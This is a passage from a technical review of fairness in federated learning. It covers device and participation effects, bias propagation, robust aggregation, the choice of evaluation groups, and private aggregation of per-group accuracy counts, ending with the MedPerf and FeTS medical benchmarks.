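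Feature skew can come from ordinary equipment. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, photographed pictures on a monitor in a dark room with nine phones, keeping the lighting and position fixed. The pictures showed twelve kinds of object. The researchers trained a model on one phone's photos and tested it on each of the others. Accuracy fell in all 72 combinations, by between 1.0% and 50.7%, with a mean of 19.4%. (These are apparently percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points.)

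| Phone | Share of clients in the federated test | Mean drop on this phone for models trained on another |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S6 | 38% | 20.3% |
| Galaxy S9 | 27% | 13.8% |
| Galaxy S22 | 12% | 33.6% |
| LG G4 | 8% | 21.7% |
| LG G7 | 5% | 13.3% |
| Nexus 5X | 4% | 16.7% |
| Pixel 2 | 3% | 18.3% |
| LG Velvet | 2% | 15.6% |
| Pixel 5 | 1% | 21.2% |

The drop in accuracy between two phones depends on which one supplied the training data. A model trained on Galaxy S9 data lost 50.7% of its accuracy when tested on the S22, but a model trained on S22 data lost only 21.9% when tested on the S9.

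Kim and colleagues then ran federated training with each phone represented in proportion to its market share. Accuracy was 3.2% to 16.9% lower on the seven less common phones than on the Galaxy S6 and S9. Rarity was only part of the cause. The S22 was the third most common phone but had the lowest accuracy, and in the table, models trained on other phones also did worst on its photos. Accuracy on some older phones, including the S6, rose when the researchers left that phone out of training.

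Much of the difference came from the phones' image-processing software. Testing a model on photos without white balance, which corrects the colours, cut its accuracy by 56%. Colour differences had little effect in the earlier experiment with colour filters. This may be because nodes with filtered images took part in that training, whereas Kim and colleagues' model was never trained on photos without white balance.

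Heart monitors show a similar problem. With recordings from four types of sensor, a model trained with FedAvg gave heart rates for the same person that differed by 31.8% on average. On FLAIR, a collection of users' photos from more than a thousand types of device, FedAvg's precision had a standard deviation of about 16 points across device types. Some of that spread must have causes other than the device, because people also photograph different things.

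### Unequal participation

A client's weight affects training only when the client takes part. In *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) simulated federated training using activity they had recorded from 136,000 phones over a week. A phone could train only while it was idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in a simulation where all phones were equally fast and always available. More than 30% of phones had never taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy.

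Low participation reduces a group's share of the updates. In the one-parameter example, if the minority's devices take part half as often as the majority's, the minority's share falls from 1/16 to 1/31. The shared value also moves to 1/31, and the minority's loss becomes 900 times the majority's.

Yang and colleagues did not observe this kind of harm. On a handwriting task, accuracy was 61.1% or less for a tenth of phones, whether participation was realistic or ideal. But they had assigned the activity records to the handwriting data at random, so the phones that rarely took part had the same kinds of data as the others. For a next-word task, they also had text typed on the recorded phones, and matching each phone's activity to its own text instead of assigning it at random made little difference. Their study shows that many phones go unrepresented, but not that the model is less accurate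 for those phones.

*On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Abdelmoniem, Ho et al., 2021) used the same simulator to test about 1,500 configurations. Differences in hardware mostly lowered the average accuracy, while differences in availability mostly made accuracy less even across clients.

Whether a phone takes part in training can depend on its hardware, because developers sometimes exclude slow phones so that the others don't have to wait. In tests on predicting where users will go next, *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) found that excluding low-end phones reduced a measure of fairness by 16.23% and left accuracy largely unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a phone's hardware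 often reflects its owner's income and background, so excluding slow phones can also exclude particular groups of people.

Some people never join the training. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) distinguishes enrolment, which may depend on consent or the phone's software, from participation in each round. A developer can correct for enrolled phones that are often offline by giving their updates more weight. But if the enrolled phones don't represent the intended users, an error remains that more rounds of training cannot remove. This error grows with the error in the weights and with the differences between clients' data. Morishita's experiments use only synthetic data. The same problem affects evaluation, because an average over enrolled clients also leaves out people who never enrol.

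### How bias spreads between participants

The minority can also be a group within every participant's data, such as the women in each hospital's records. In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) studied such groups using US census data. Their 51 participants were the fifty states and Puerto Rico. Each had 1,000 training examples and took part in every round, so neither unequal amounts of data nor unequal participation could explain the results.

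They compared three ways of training: each participant trains a model alone (standalone), one model trains on everyone's pooled data (centralized), or the participants train a shared model with FedAvg. To measure bias, they compared the rate of positive predictions, such as high income, across groups of people with the same true label. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference in this rate between two groups. The table shows it in percentage points, averaged over the participants.

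| Task | Groups | Standalone | Centralized | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 14.6 | 17.7 | 19.8 |
| Income | Race | 50.6 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Health coverage | Sex | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Health coverage | Race | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.1 |
| Employment | Sex | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Employment | Race | 37.4 | 24.3 | 23.7 |

On the income task, FedAvg raised average accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5%, but the gap between the sexes grew from 14.6 to 19.8 points. About three of those five points also appeared when a centralized model was trained on all the data in one place, so federated training does not explain the whole increase. Whether it explains the other two is uncertain, because the centralized result had a standard deviation of three points across runs. On the health and employment tasks, the gaps shrank with FedAvg, which did about as well as centralized training or slightly better.

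The averages also hide how FedAvg moves participants towards a middle level of bias. States whose standalone models had large gaps tended to get a fairer model from FedAvg, and states with small gaps tended to get a less fair one. To trace the cause, Chang and Shokri recomputed each round's average without one participant's update. They found that participants with more biased standalone models tended to widen the others' gaps.

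Because sex was one of the model's inputs, the researchers could identify the 104 parameters, out of 1,792, that acted on it directly. Dividing these by ten reduced the gap from 19.8 to 5 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 96 points. This result may not hold for models that infer a person's sex or race from other inputs, such as a postcode.

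Later studies report mixed results. In *FairFML* (2024), which used 7,425 cardiac arrest cases divided among four or six sites, FedAvg was occasionally fairer than both local and centralized training. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared local training with a federated method that, unlike ordinary FedAvg, adapts the model to each centre. The federated method improved results at 24 of 25 centres and reduced the differences between them. However, the gaps measured in that study were between centres.

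### Defences that discard unusual updates

Some networks include defences against Byzantine participants, which send faulty or malicious updates. A simple defence is to take the median of each parameter instead of the average. If the sixteen nodes in the one-parameter example each submit their own best value, the average is 1/16 but the median is 0, so the minority has no influence.

*On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested six such defences on three image datasets. All six produced less equal results across groups than weighted averaging did, even when nobody attacked the network. The paper attributes this to the defences treating statistically unusual updates as attacks, which penalizes honest participants with minority data.

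The results from real hospitals are less uniform. Malkani tested several defences in server-based networks and found that most reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital. One defence, the median, roughly halved that hospital's influence compared with equal weighting, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%.

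In the skin data, the largest centre sent unusual updates and lost influence. With the geometric median, a related defence, accuracy at the smallest centre rose from 76.6% to 91.3%. But overall balanced accuracy fell by five points, and the worst-served centre, which was not the smallest, lost six points.

Weighting the median by data size had a more drastic effect. The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was always that centre's own update. The other five centres had almost no influence, and accuracy at the second-largest was 43.1%, against 74.3% under FedAvg with the same weights. Those five centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the network.

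## Choosing the groups and their test data

The groups that evaluators choose in advance to compare determine which gaps they can find. Because each centre had its own result, Malkani could see that the weighted median failed five of the six skin centres. Those results would not have revealed a failure that affected, say, older patients at every centre.

### Participants, clusters and people

The simplest choice is to treat each participant as a group, because the network already records which results came from which participant. But mistakes often harm someone other than the participant. In their review *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) point out that a phone's owner usually both supplies the data and uses the model, whereas a hospital supplies data about patients, who bear the consequences. Equal accuracy across hospitals does not guarantee equal accuracy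 for the patient groups inside them. According to *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024), the guarantee holds only in special cases, such as when each participant's data come from a single group.

Evaluators can also group participants that share a scanner, a type of phone, a region or a language. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical imaging tests for federated learning, includes 1,856 prostate images from six sources. Four sources used Siemens scanners and supplied 1,211 of the images, one used Philips and one used General Electric. Pooling the four Siemens sources gives a steadier estimate for that brand, but grouping by manufacturer cannot separate the effect of a General Electric scanner from that of the one hospital that used it. Some sources can't be grouped by equipment. In the same collection,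 one source of eye images used three camera models, and two of the four ultrasound sources don't name their machine.

The last option is to group people by sex, age or race, regardless of which institution holds their records. *FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, calls consistent accuracy across institutions "site fairness" and equal results across these demographic groups "group fairness". Comparing these groups requires a demographic label for every person in the test data, which is harder to collect privately than a hospital's name.

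| Group | What the evaluator needs to know | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single participant | Which participant sent each result | Gaps between people within a participant |
| Cluster of participants | Scanner, device, region or language | Differences within the cluster, and participants that belong to several clusters |
| People across participants | Sex, age, race or similar for each person | Opposite gaps at different participants, which can cancel out |

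### When local and global gaps disagree

A gap between two groups of people can be local (within one participant's data) or global (across all participants' combined data). The two can differ completely, as in these two invented networks of two hospitals each.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case one:** hospital 1 | 90% of 900 | 90% of 100 | 90% |
| Hospital 2 | 60% of 100 | 60% of 900 | 60% |
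| Total | 87% | 63% | 75% |
| **Case two:** hospital 1 | 90% of 500 | 60% of 500 | 75% |
| Hospital 2 | 60% of 500 | 90% of 500 | 75% |
| Total | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In case one, neither hospital has a gap between the groups, but accuracy for group B is 24 points lower overall because most of its members go to the hospital where the model works badly. Comparing the hospitals would reveal the problem. In case two, each hospital has a 30-point gap between the groups, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel. The hospitals have equal accuracy and so do the groups, so an evaluator would find the problem only by looking at each group within each hospital.

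A short formula separates the two effects. Let $q_{h|A}$ be the share of group A's patients who are at hospital $h$, and $\text{acc}_{A,h}$ the model's accuracy for them. Then

$$\text{acc}_A - \text{acc}_B = \sum_h q_{h|A}\,(\text{acc}_{A,h} - \text{acc}_{B,h}) + \sum_h (q_{h|A} - q_{h|B})\,\text{acc}_{B,h}$$

The first sum averages the local gaps, and the second reflects where the two groups go for treatment. In case one, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.8 × 90 − 0.8 × 60 = 24 points. In case two, both sums are zero, the first because the local gaps of +30 and −30 cancel, and the second because both groups are spread evenly.

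Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, proved general results of this kind for a model's decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measure global disparity as the mutual information $I(Z;\hat{Y})$ between a person's group $Z$ and the model's decision $\hat{Y}$. This is the amount that knowing the decision reveals about the group, in bits, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Local disparity is the same quantity when the client $S$ is already known, $I(Z;\hat{Y}|S)$. They then split each into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

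$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \text{Unique} + \text{Redundant}, \qquad I(Z;\hat{Y}|S) = \text{Unique} + \text{Masked}$$

Unique disparity appears both locally and globally, while redundant disparity appears only globally. In one example of redundant disparity, one bank's customers are 90% women and the other's are 90% men, and the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second. Local disparity is zero, but global disparity is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Masked disparity appears only locally, as when a model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other.

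Removing every local disparity therefore also removes the global one if and only if there is no redundant disparity. An equal mix of groups at every client ensures there is none, and it also makes the second sum in the accuracy formula zero. Global disparity is an upper bound on local disparity if and only if there is no masked disparity. An equal mix does not rule out masked disparity, since case two has both.

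Hamman and Dutta used FedAvg to train on census records divided between two clients and varied the proportion of women at each. When the proportions were similar, unique disparity was high. As they diverged, unique disparity shrank and the other two kinds grew, so local and global results became less predictive of each other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *LoGoFair* when they compared a method designed for local fairness with one designed for global fairness. Each did much worse by the other's standard as the clients' data became more different.

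Accuracy gaps are closer to the definition of fairness that Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply to a city's network of clinics in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*. For each true diagnosis, they compare the share of patients in each group whom the model diagnoses correctly, first across the city and then within each clinic. They argue that a hospital network needs both comparisons, because the law requires it to treat everyone it serves fairly and each hospital must also be fair to its own patients. The two kinds of gap also need different repairs. In case one, the network needs to improve the model at hospital 2 for both groups. In case two, each hospital needs to improve the model for a different group.

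### Test data that match each group

After choosing the groups, an evaluator needs test data that resembles the data each group will give the model. A common test set on the server usually does not provide this. With FedAvg, every participant receives the same model, so testing it on one common set gives every participant the same score, and the measured gap between them is zero whatever the set contains.

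Decentralized learning has almost the same problem. If all 32 nodes of the 30:2 network were tested on upright images, the two minority nodes would probably score near the majority's 72%, because mixing keeps the nodes' models similar. Yet their accuracy on their own kind of image was 39%. Biswas and colleagues therefore gave each group matching test images. Matching matters even more for a method like FACADE, which gives the minority its own final layers. Those layers would score worse on upright images because they were trained to fit the minority's images.

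A server can use a common test set if it has a record of which group each item resembles and reports accuracy by type of item. Otherwise, the usual solution is for each participant to set aside some of its own data, and the way it splits the data affects the result. The prostate data include 411 images from just 30 patients at one hospital, and Zhu and colleagues assigned whole patients, rather than single images, to training or testing. If images of the same patient were in both parts, the test would partly measure how well the model had memorized that patient. Splitting by patient can leave very few people in the test set. The General Electric hospital had 12 patients, and a fifth of them is two or three people.

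Test data should also resemble a group's future data, because patients, equipment and habits change. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the earliest 63% of operations at two Florida hospitals, tuned them on the next 7% and tested them on the last 30%. At the larger hospital, the rates of eight of the nine complications differed significantly between the training and test periods. A random split would have made the training and test data nearly identical and the test too easy.

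### Participants who never trained

Even well-matched test data from the participants leave out the hospitals and phone owners who use the model without having trained it. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, proposed a three-way split to measure how the model does for them. The evaluator first sets aside some clients entirely, for example 20%. Each remaining client then trains on 80% of its data and keeps 20% for testing. This gives three accuracies and two gaps:

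- The **out-of-sample gap** is the participants' accuracy on their training data minus their accuracy on their new data.
- The **participation gap** is the participants' accuracy on their new data minus the accuracy for clients that never trained.

(The formal definitions use expected loss, so they subtract in the opposite order.) Testing only on participants' new data misses the participation gap, and comparing training data only with unseen clients combines the two gaps.

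Yuan and colleagues measured both on six tasks. The table gives the average accuracy, weighted by data, and the accuracy of the client at the 5th percentile, which does better than only 5% of clients.

| Task | Average, participants | Average, never trained | Participation gap | 5th percentile, participants | 5th percentile, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 | 100% | 91.7% |
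| Digits and letters | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 | 46.9% | 46.4% |
| Next character, Shakespeare | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| Next word, Stack Overflow | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 | 20.1% | 20.0% |

The average gaps are small, from 0.3 to 3 points. For handwritten digits, the gap at the 5th percentile is 8.3 points, but this may reflect a single error, since a client that misclassifies one of twelve test digits scores 91.7%. Federated training does not cause the participation gap. When the researchers pooled the participants' data and trained one model centrally, the gap on CIFAR-100 was still 4.3 points.

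The gap generally shrank as more clients participated. Spreading the data across more clients helped even when the total amount stayed the same. On the digits, training on 8 examples from each of 80% of the clients gave better results than training on 128 examples from each of 5%, both for participants and for clients that never trained.

Later theory gives a reason for this. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) proves a limit on the participation gap that depends on how much the finished model reveals about which clients trained it. If training satisfies differential privacy, a formal restriction on how much the data can affect the model, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so quadrupling the participants halves it. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*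 (2026) also derives separate limits for the two gaps. But Wang and colleagues assume that participants are independent random draws from the whole population, and real participants often are not, as Morishita's distinction between enrolment and participation makes clear.

The measured gaps depend on a similar assumption, because the researchers chose the excluded clients at random. If an evaluator sets aside six of the 32 nodes in the 30:2 network at random, there is a 66% chance that neither minority node is among them. The participation gap would then describe only the majority.

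One solution is to set aside a share of every group. *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning* (2026) tested a method that gives each client a model sized for its device. When 20% of the clients in each size class were excluded from training, the method lost little accuracy on them. A harsher test excluded every client in the smallest class. An earlier method, FIARSE, then became much less accurate for those clients, and its accuracy in other classes also fell. The new method lost accuracy too, but less. Excluding a whole group estimates what would happen if, for example, nobody with a cheap phone could join.

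Results from existing participants still help predict how newcomers will fare. Zhu and colleagues compared 13 methods on medical images and found that those that worked well across the participating clients also tended to work well on data from unseen sources.

### Reporting by hospital and by patient group

The Florida study combines several of these choices. It covers 79,850 operations in Gainesville and 28,636 in Jacksonville, and predicts nine complications. Ren and colleagues trained the federated model with SCAFFOLD, which corrects for differences between clients' data. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the complication than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows some of the results for predictions made before surgery.

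| Complication | Federated model, Gainesville | Federated model, Jacksonville | Gainesville's own model, Jacksonville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Long mechanical ventilation | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Wound complications | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The federated model was worse at Jacksonville for seven of the nine complications, by up to 0.09. The last column suggests that by using a model it had not helped to train, Jacksonville would have lost 0.05 for intensive care and ventilation, and much less for the other three.

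Within each hospital, the researchers also compared performance by patients' sex, race, age and type of surgery. Of the nine complications, only sepsis and death at Gainesville and death at Jacksonville showed a significant difference between African American and other patients. Performance differed significantly by sex for three complications at Gainesville and five at Jacksonville. It differed by type of surgery for almost every complication and was lowest for heart, chest and brain operations. A model trained on the pooled data had similar patterns, so federated training probably did not create them.

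The findings of no difference are worth reporting because they help a hospital decide where to look first. They do not prove that the groups fare equally, because the comparison can miss a real difference when a group is small, and it puts White, Asian and all other patients into one category.

Reporting results by race separately for each hospital avoided a version of case one. In the training data, 49% of African American patients came from Jacksonville, compared with 22% of White patients. Because the model usually did worse there, combining the hospitals could have produced a racial gap even for complications where neither hospital had one. That global gap would be real for the patients, but it would be caused by the model's lower performance at Jacksonville.

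One of the most useful distinctions was whether the code for a patient's planned operation was missing. It was missing for 36% of patients at Jacksonville but only 5% at Gainesville. Among the Jacksonville patients for whom the federated model corrected the Gainesville model's mistakes about intensive care and ventilation, it was missing for 38% to 53%. Grouping patients only by sex, age and race would not have revealed this.

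### What artificial splits can show

Taik and colleagues examined 121 papers on fairness in federated learning published up to the end of 2024, and fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the field the methods were meant for. Most divided a standard dataset into simulated clients. Healthcare was the most common motivation for papers on equal performance across clients, but most of those papers tested on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, using uneven labels or rotated images to simulate the differences between hospitals. Of the papers on fairness between demographic groups, only one both described a real federated use and tested on data from it.

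Taik and colleagues object that this treats a rare label or an unusual rotation as a substitute for real disadvantage. Invented clients also usually have equal computing power and equal reasons to take part, whereas a poorly funded clinic may have unusual patients, old equipment and an unreliable connection together.

Artificial splits do have the great advantage of control. The 16:16 split let Biswas and colleagues trace their gap to rarity, and researchers can't rearrange real hospitals that way. Such a split can therefore show that a mechanism exists and whether a method counteracts it, but not how large the gap will be in a real network.

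Some splits can't reveal a participation gap. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of dividing handwritten digits among clients. The first gave each client one writer's digits. The second gave clients very different mixtures of digits but drew each digit from all the writers. The second split had more label skew but almost no participation gap, because a new client brought no new handwriting. Splits based on rotated images have the same limitation, because every node with upside-down images holds a random sample of the same kind of image, so a new one would hold nothing unfamiliar.

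For datasets without natural clients, Yuan and colleagues suggest grouping images by appearance. A pretrained network first converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. An algorithm then sorts the images of each label into clusters, and a matching step combines similar clusters from different labels into one client. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this restored a participation gap like those in naturally divided data. The clients are still artificial, and they differ only in ways that the pretrained network can detect.

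### When group membership is unknown

Evaluators often don't know who belongs to which group. Papadaki and colleagues note that labels such as race or religion may be expensive to collect, need specialist knowledge or be restricted by privacy law, and that the groups the law protects vary by place and change over time. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, had already listed missing group labels as a key problem and suggested aiming instead for "equal access to effective models", whoever the users are. The simplest way to evaluate this is to measure how much accuracy varies across participants, which needs no group labels but misses gaps within each participant's data.

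Groups can also be inferred. Many methods cluster people by other information and use the clusters in place of the real groups. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) warns that the clusters may not match the real groups, especially when many of those groups are unknown, and that health privacy rules can restrict inferring group membership. FACADE infers groups of nodes from the model itself. In each round, a node tries every set of final layers and joins the group whose layers give the lowest loss on its data. The designer must guess the number of groups in advance, although Biswas and colleagues report that the method still works well when the guess is somewhat wrong. Groups found this way can help locate a problem, but an evaluator should not label them with a race or a sex.

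The evaluator can also skip the groups and measure the worst-served part of the data. Papadaki and colleagues use the conditional value at risk, a measure of the average loss $L$ over the worst share $\rho$ of all items:

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(L) = \min_{c}\ \left( c + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, L - c)\big] \right)$$

The best $c$ is the loss that separates the worst share $\rho$ of the data from the rest. No group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ can have a higher average loss than this worst share, even if nobody has thought to define that group. The same $c$ must apply to every client. Taking the worst tenth at each client would include small losses from a well-served hospital and leave out some large losses from a badly served one.

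If the loss only records whether each answer is right, this measure adds nothing to the bound that follows from the average accuracy. It becomes informative with a loss that reflects the model's confidence, such as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Two models can both get every item in their worst tenth wrong, but if one gives the correct labels a probability of 30% and the other 2%, their losses on those items are 1.2 and 3.9.

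The worst tenth will include mislabelled and ambiguous items, and Papadaki and colleagues stress that it may not correspond to any one demographic group. The evaluator can still use its distribution to guide the search. If a hospital holds 5% of the test items but 30% of those above the threshold $c$, the evaluator can start there and look for a scanner, a missing code or a group of patients that explains the difference.

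## Collecting results per group when data cannot be pooled

An evaluator can compute the model's accuracy for each group without collecting records from the hospitals or phones that hold them. Each participant only has to report how many test items it has from each group and how many of those the model labels correctly.

### Counts instead of percentages

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. The coordinator fixes the model, the list of groups and the rule for what counts as correct, and sends all three to every participant.
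2. Participant $k$ runs the model on its own test data. For each group $g$ it counts the test items, $n_{k,g}$, and the correct answers, $c_{k,g}$. It enters zeros for groups it doesn't have.
3. Each participant masks or encrypts its counts and sends them to the server.
4. The server adds them up and learns only the totals.
5. It divides one total by the other to get the group's accuracy, $A_g = \sum_k c_{k,g} / \sum_k n_{k,g}$.

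Sending percentages is riskier because someone has to choose the right weights. Suppose one hospital has 900 test patients, ten of them in the minority, and the model gets nine of those ten right. Another hospital has 100 test patients, 90 of them in the minority, and the model gets 45 of those 90 right. The model's accuracy for the minority across both hospitals is 54%. If the hospitals send 90% and 50% instead, and the software weights these by each hospital's total number of patients, the result is 86%.

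For measures other than accuracy, weighting each site's result by the group's size there can still give the wrong figure. Precision, for example, is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. If two hospitals have the same number of patients from the group, and 90 of 100 positive predictions are right at one and 1 of 10 at the other, the precision over both is 91/110, or 83%, but the size-weighted average is 50%.

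*FLAM* measured such errors in networks of four participants. Size-weighted averaging reproduced accuracy exactly, but it missed the true value of one version of precision by up to 0.39 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors grew with the differences between participants. Summing the components first and calculating the measure afterwards removed the error in every case. For the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, the components for each class are true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

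$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k + \sum_k (FP_k + FN_k)}$$

Participants can send $FP_k + FN_k$ as one number, which reveals a little less than sending them separately. The AUROC is harder to split by hospital because it compares patients across hospitals. Participants can approximate it by counting the patients in each band of predicted risk.

### Revealing only the totals

Small counts can expose individuals. If a clinic reports that the model correctly diagnosed none of its three patients from a group, anyone who knows those patients and the model's predictions learns something about their health. Secure aggregation lets a server learn a sum without seeing the numbers in it. In one common design, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

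| Hospital | Correct answers | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +70, +31 | 113 |
| 2 | 5 | −70, +46 | −19 |
| 3 | 20 | −31, −46 | −57 |
| Total | 37 | 0 | 37 |

Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each masked number looks random. They also need a way to remove the masks of a participant that drops out.

Encryption can also hide each institution's counts. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), the server adds encrypted counts without being able to read them, and several institutions must cooperate to decrypt the total. Each institution must also prove that its count lies between zero and its number of records. This rules out impossible numbers, but an institution could still hide poor results by reporting 45 correct answers instead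 of 30.

A published total can reveal a participant's count. *A Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption Approach to Confidential Federated Kaplan Meier Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that any site can subtract its own counts from the total, and that with two sites the remainder is the other site's count. Publishing totals from before and after a hospital joins reveals that hospital's count by the same subtraction.

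Adding random noise to published results limits what anyone can learn by subtracting one result from another. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy and more noise. The noise for counts is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}/\epsilon$.

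The error in a group's result depends on who adds the noise. In Ali and colleagues' design, every institution adds its own. At their privacy budget of 0.5, the noise from each institution has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the combined noise from a hundred institutions has a standard deviation of 28. For a group with 200 test items in the whole network, this causes an error of 14 percentage points. Adding noise once, to the total, would reduce the error to 1.4 points. Secure aggregation makes this possible without a trusted server, because each participant can add a small share of the noise. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) concludes that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy is then the same as for a central database.

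In both cases the error in points is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so a group half as large needs twice the budget for the same precision. Ali and colleagues formalize this for the difference in how often a model gives two groups a positive decision. They state that checking this difference to within a tolerance $\tau$ requires an $\epsilon$ of at least $2/(\tau n)$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller group. Their proof sketch assumes a tolerance smaller than the effect of a single person, so the formula may not be a reliable threshold for the larger tolerances evaluators would use in practice.

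### Getting the same totals without a server

Nodes in a decentralized network can find the totals by gossip averaging, in which each node repeatedly averages its counts with its neighbours', as it does with models in D-PSGD. Suppose four nodes, A to D, form a ring, and only A and D have test items from the minority. A has 27 correct out of 90, and D has 21 out of 30. In each round, every node replaces its correct count and its item count with the mean of that count across itself and its two neighbours.

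| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 / 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 30 |
| 1 | 16 / 40 | 9 / 30 | 7 / 10 | 16 / 40 |
| 2 | 13.7 / 36.7 | 10.7 / 26.7 | 10.7 / 26.7 | 13 / 30 |
| 4 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 11.9 / 29.6 | 11.9 / 29.6 | 12.1 / 30 |

The counts at all four nodes approach 12 correct out of 30, a quarter of the true totals of 48 and 120, so each node can calculate the minority's accuracy as 40%. In this ring, each round reduces the remaining error to a third of its size, and after four rounds the nodes' estimates lie between 39.6% and 40.4%. Averaging A's 30% with D's 70% would have given 50%.

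The method works because this mixing leaves the sum unchanged, as it does with models. Epidemic Learning's random, one-way messages may not preserve the sum in every round, so its nodes would need a fixed ring or two-way exchanges for this step. In the first round, neighbours see each other's real counts. Nodes can prevent this by adding masks that cancel out, as they would when reporting to a server, although large masks take more rounds to average out.

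### Evaluation across hospitals: MedPerf and FeTS

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPerf, an open platform that sends models to hospitals for testing. A committee defines the clinical task and supplies three software packages: one prepares and checks the data, one contains a reference model, and one calculates the scores. Other developers submit their models in the same format. Each hospital downloads the packages, runs them on its own computers and looks at the results. Nothing goes to the MedPerf server until the hospital approves it.

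Karargyris and colleagues argue that sharing only evaluation scores is much safer for patients than federated training, because a few scores contain far less information than a model update. Developers take on a risk instead, because their models leave their control. MedPerf collects separate scores from each hospital rather than a securely aggregated total, so a hospital where a model performs poorly stays visible.

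The main use of federated evaluation so far has been the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, with 2,625 test cases. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data. The developers had trained the models on pooled data, so the results show what federated evaluation can find but don't measure the effects of federated training.

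The main score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline $\hat{Y}$ and an expert's outline $Y$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y| + |\hat{Y}|}$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and two experts outlining the same tumour agree at about 0.83. The top-ranked model had a median above 0.9 at most institutions. But many of the models did worse at a few institutions, including 10, 11, 16 and 30, usually on the tumour core and on the part that lights up with contrast dye. The best models had similar scores at any one institution, while scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing a model would therefore learn more from the models' scores on its own data than from the ranking.

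The model failed on individual scans even at institutions with high median scores, and at some that had supplied training data. Zenk and colleagues examined the worst cases they could access. In some, the model had labelled damage from another disease as swelling around the tumour. In others, it had missed a small bright spot away from the main tumour or marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue.

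Errors in the expert outlines caused some of the low scores. The organizers inspected 1,201 of the test cases and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), such as empty outlines or bleeding marked as tumour. Excluding these cases from the final analysis did not change the results significantly. Many hospitals had also produced their outlines by correcting the output of earlier models, which may have favoured similar models in the competition. When one hospital has a low score, its labels are worth checking before blaming the model. Cases where a strong model disagrees with the expert are a good place to start, because the lowest-scoring fifth of cases contained 54% of the faulty outlines.

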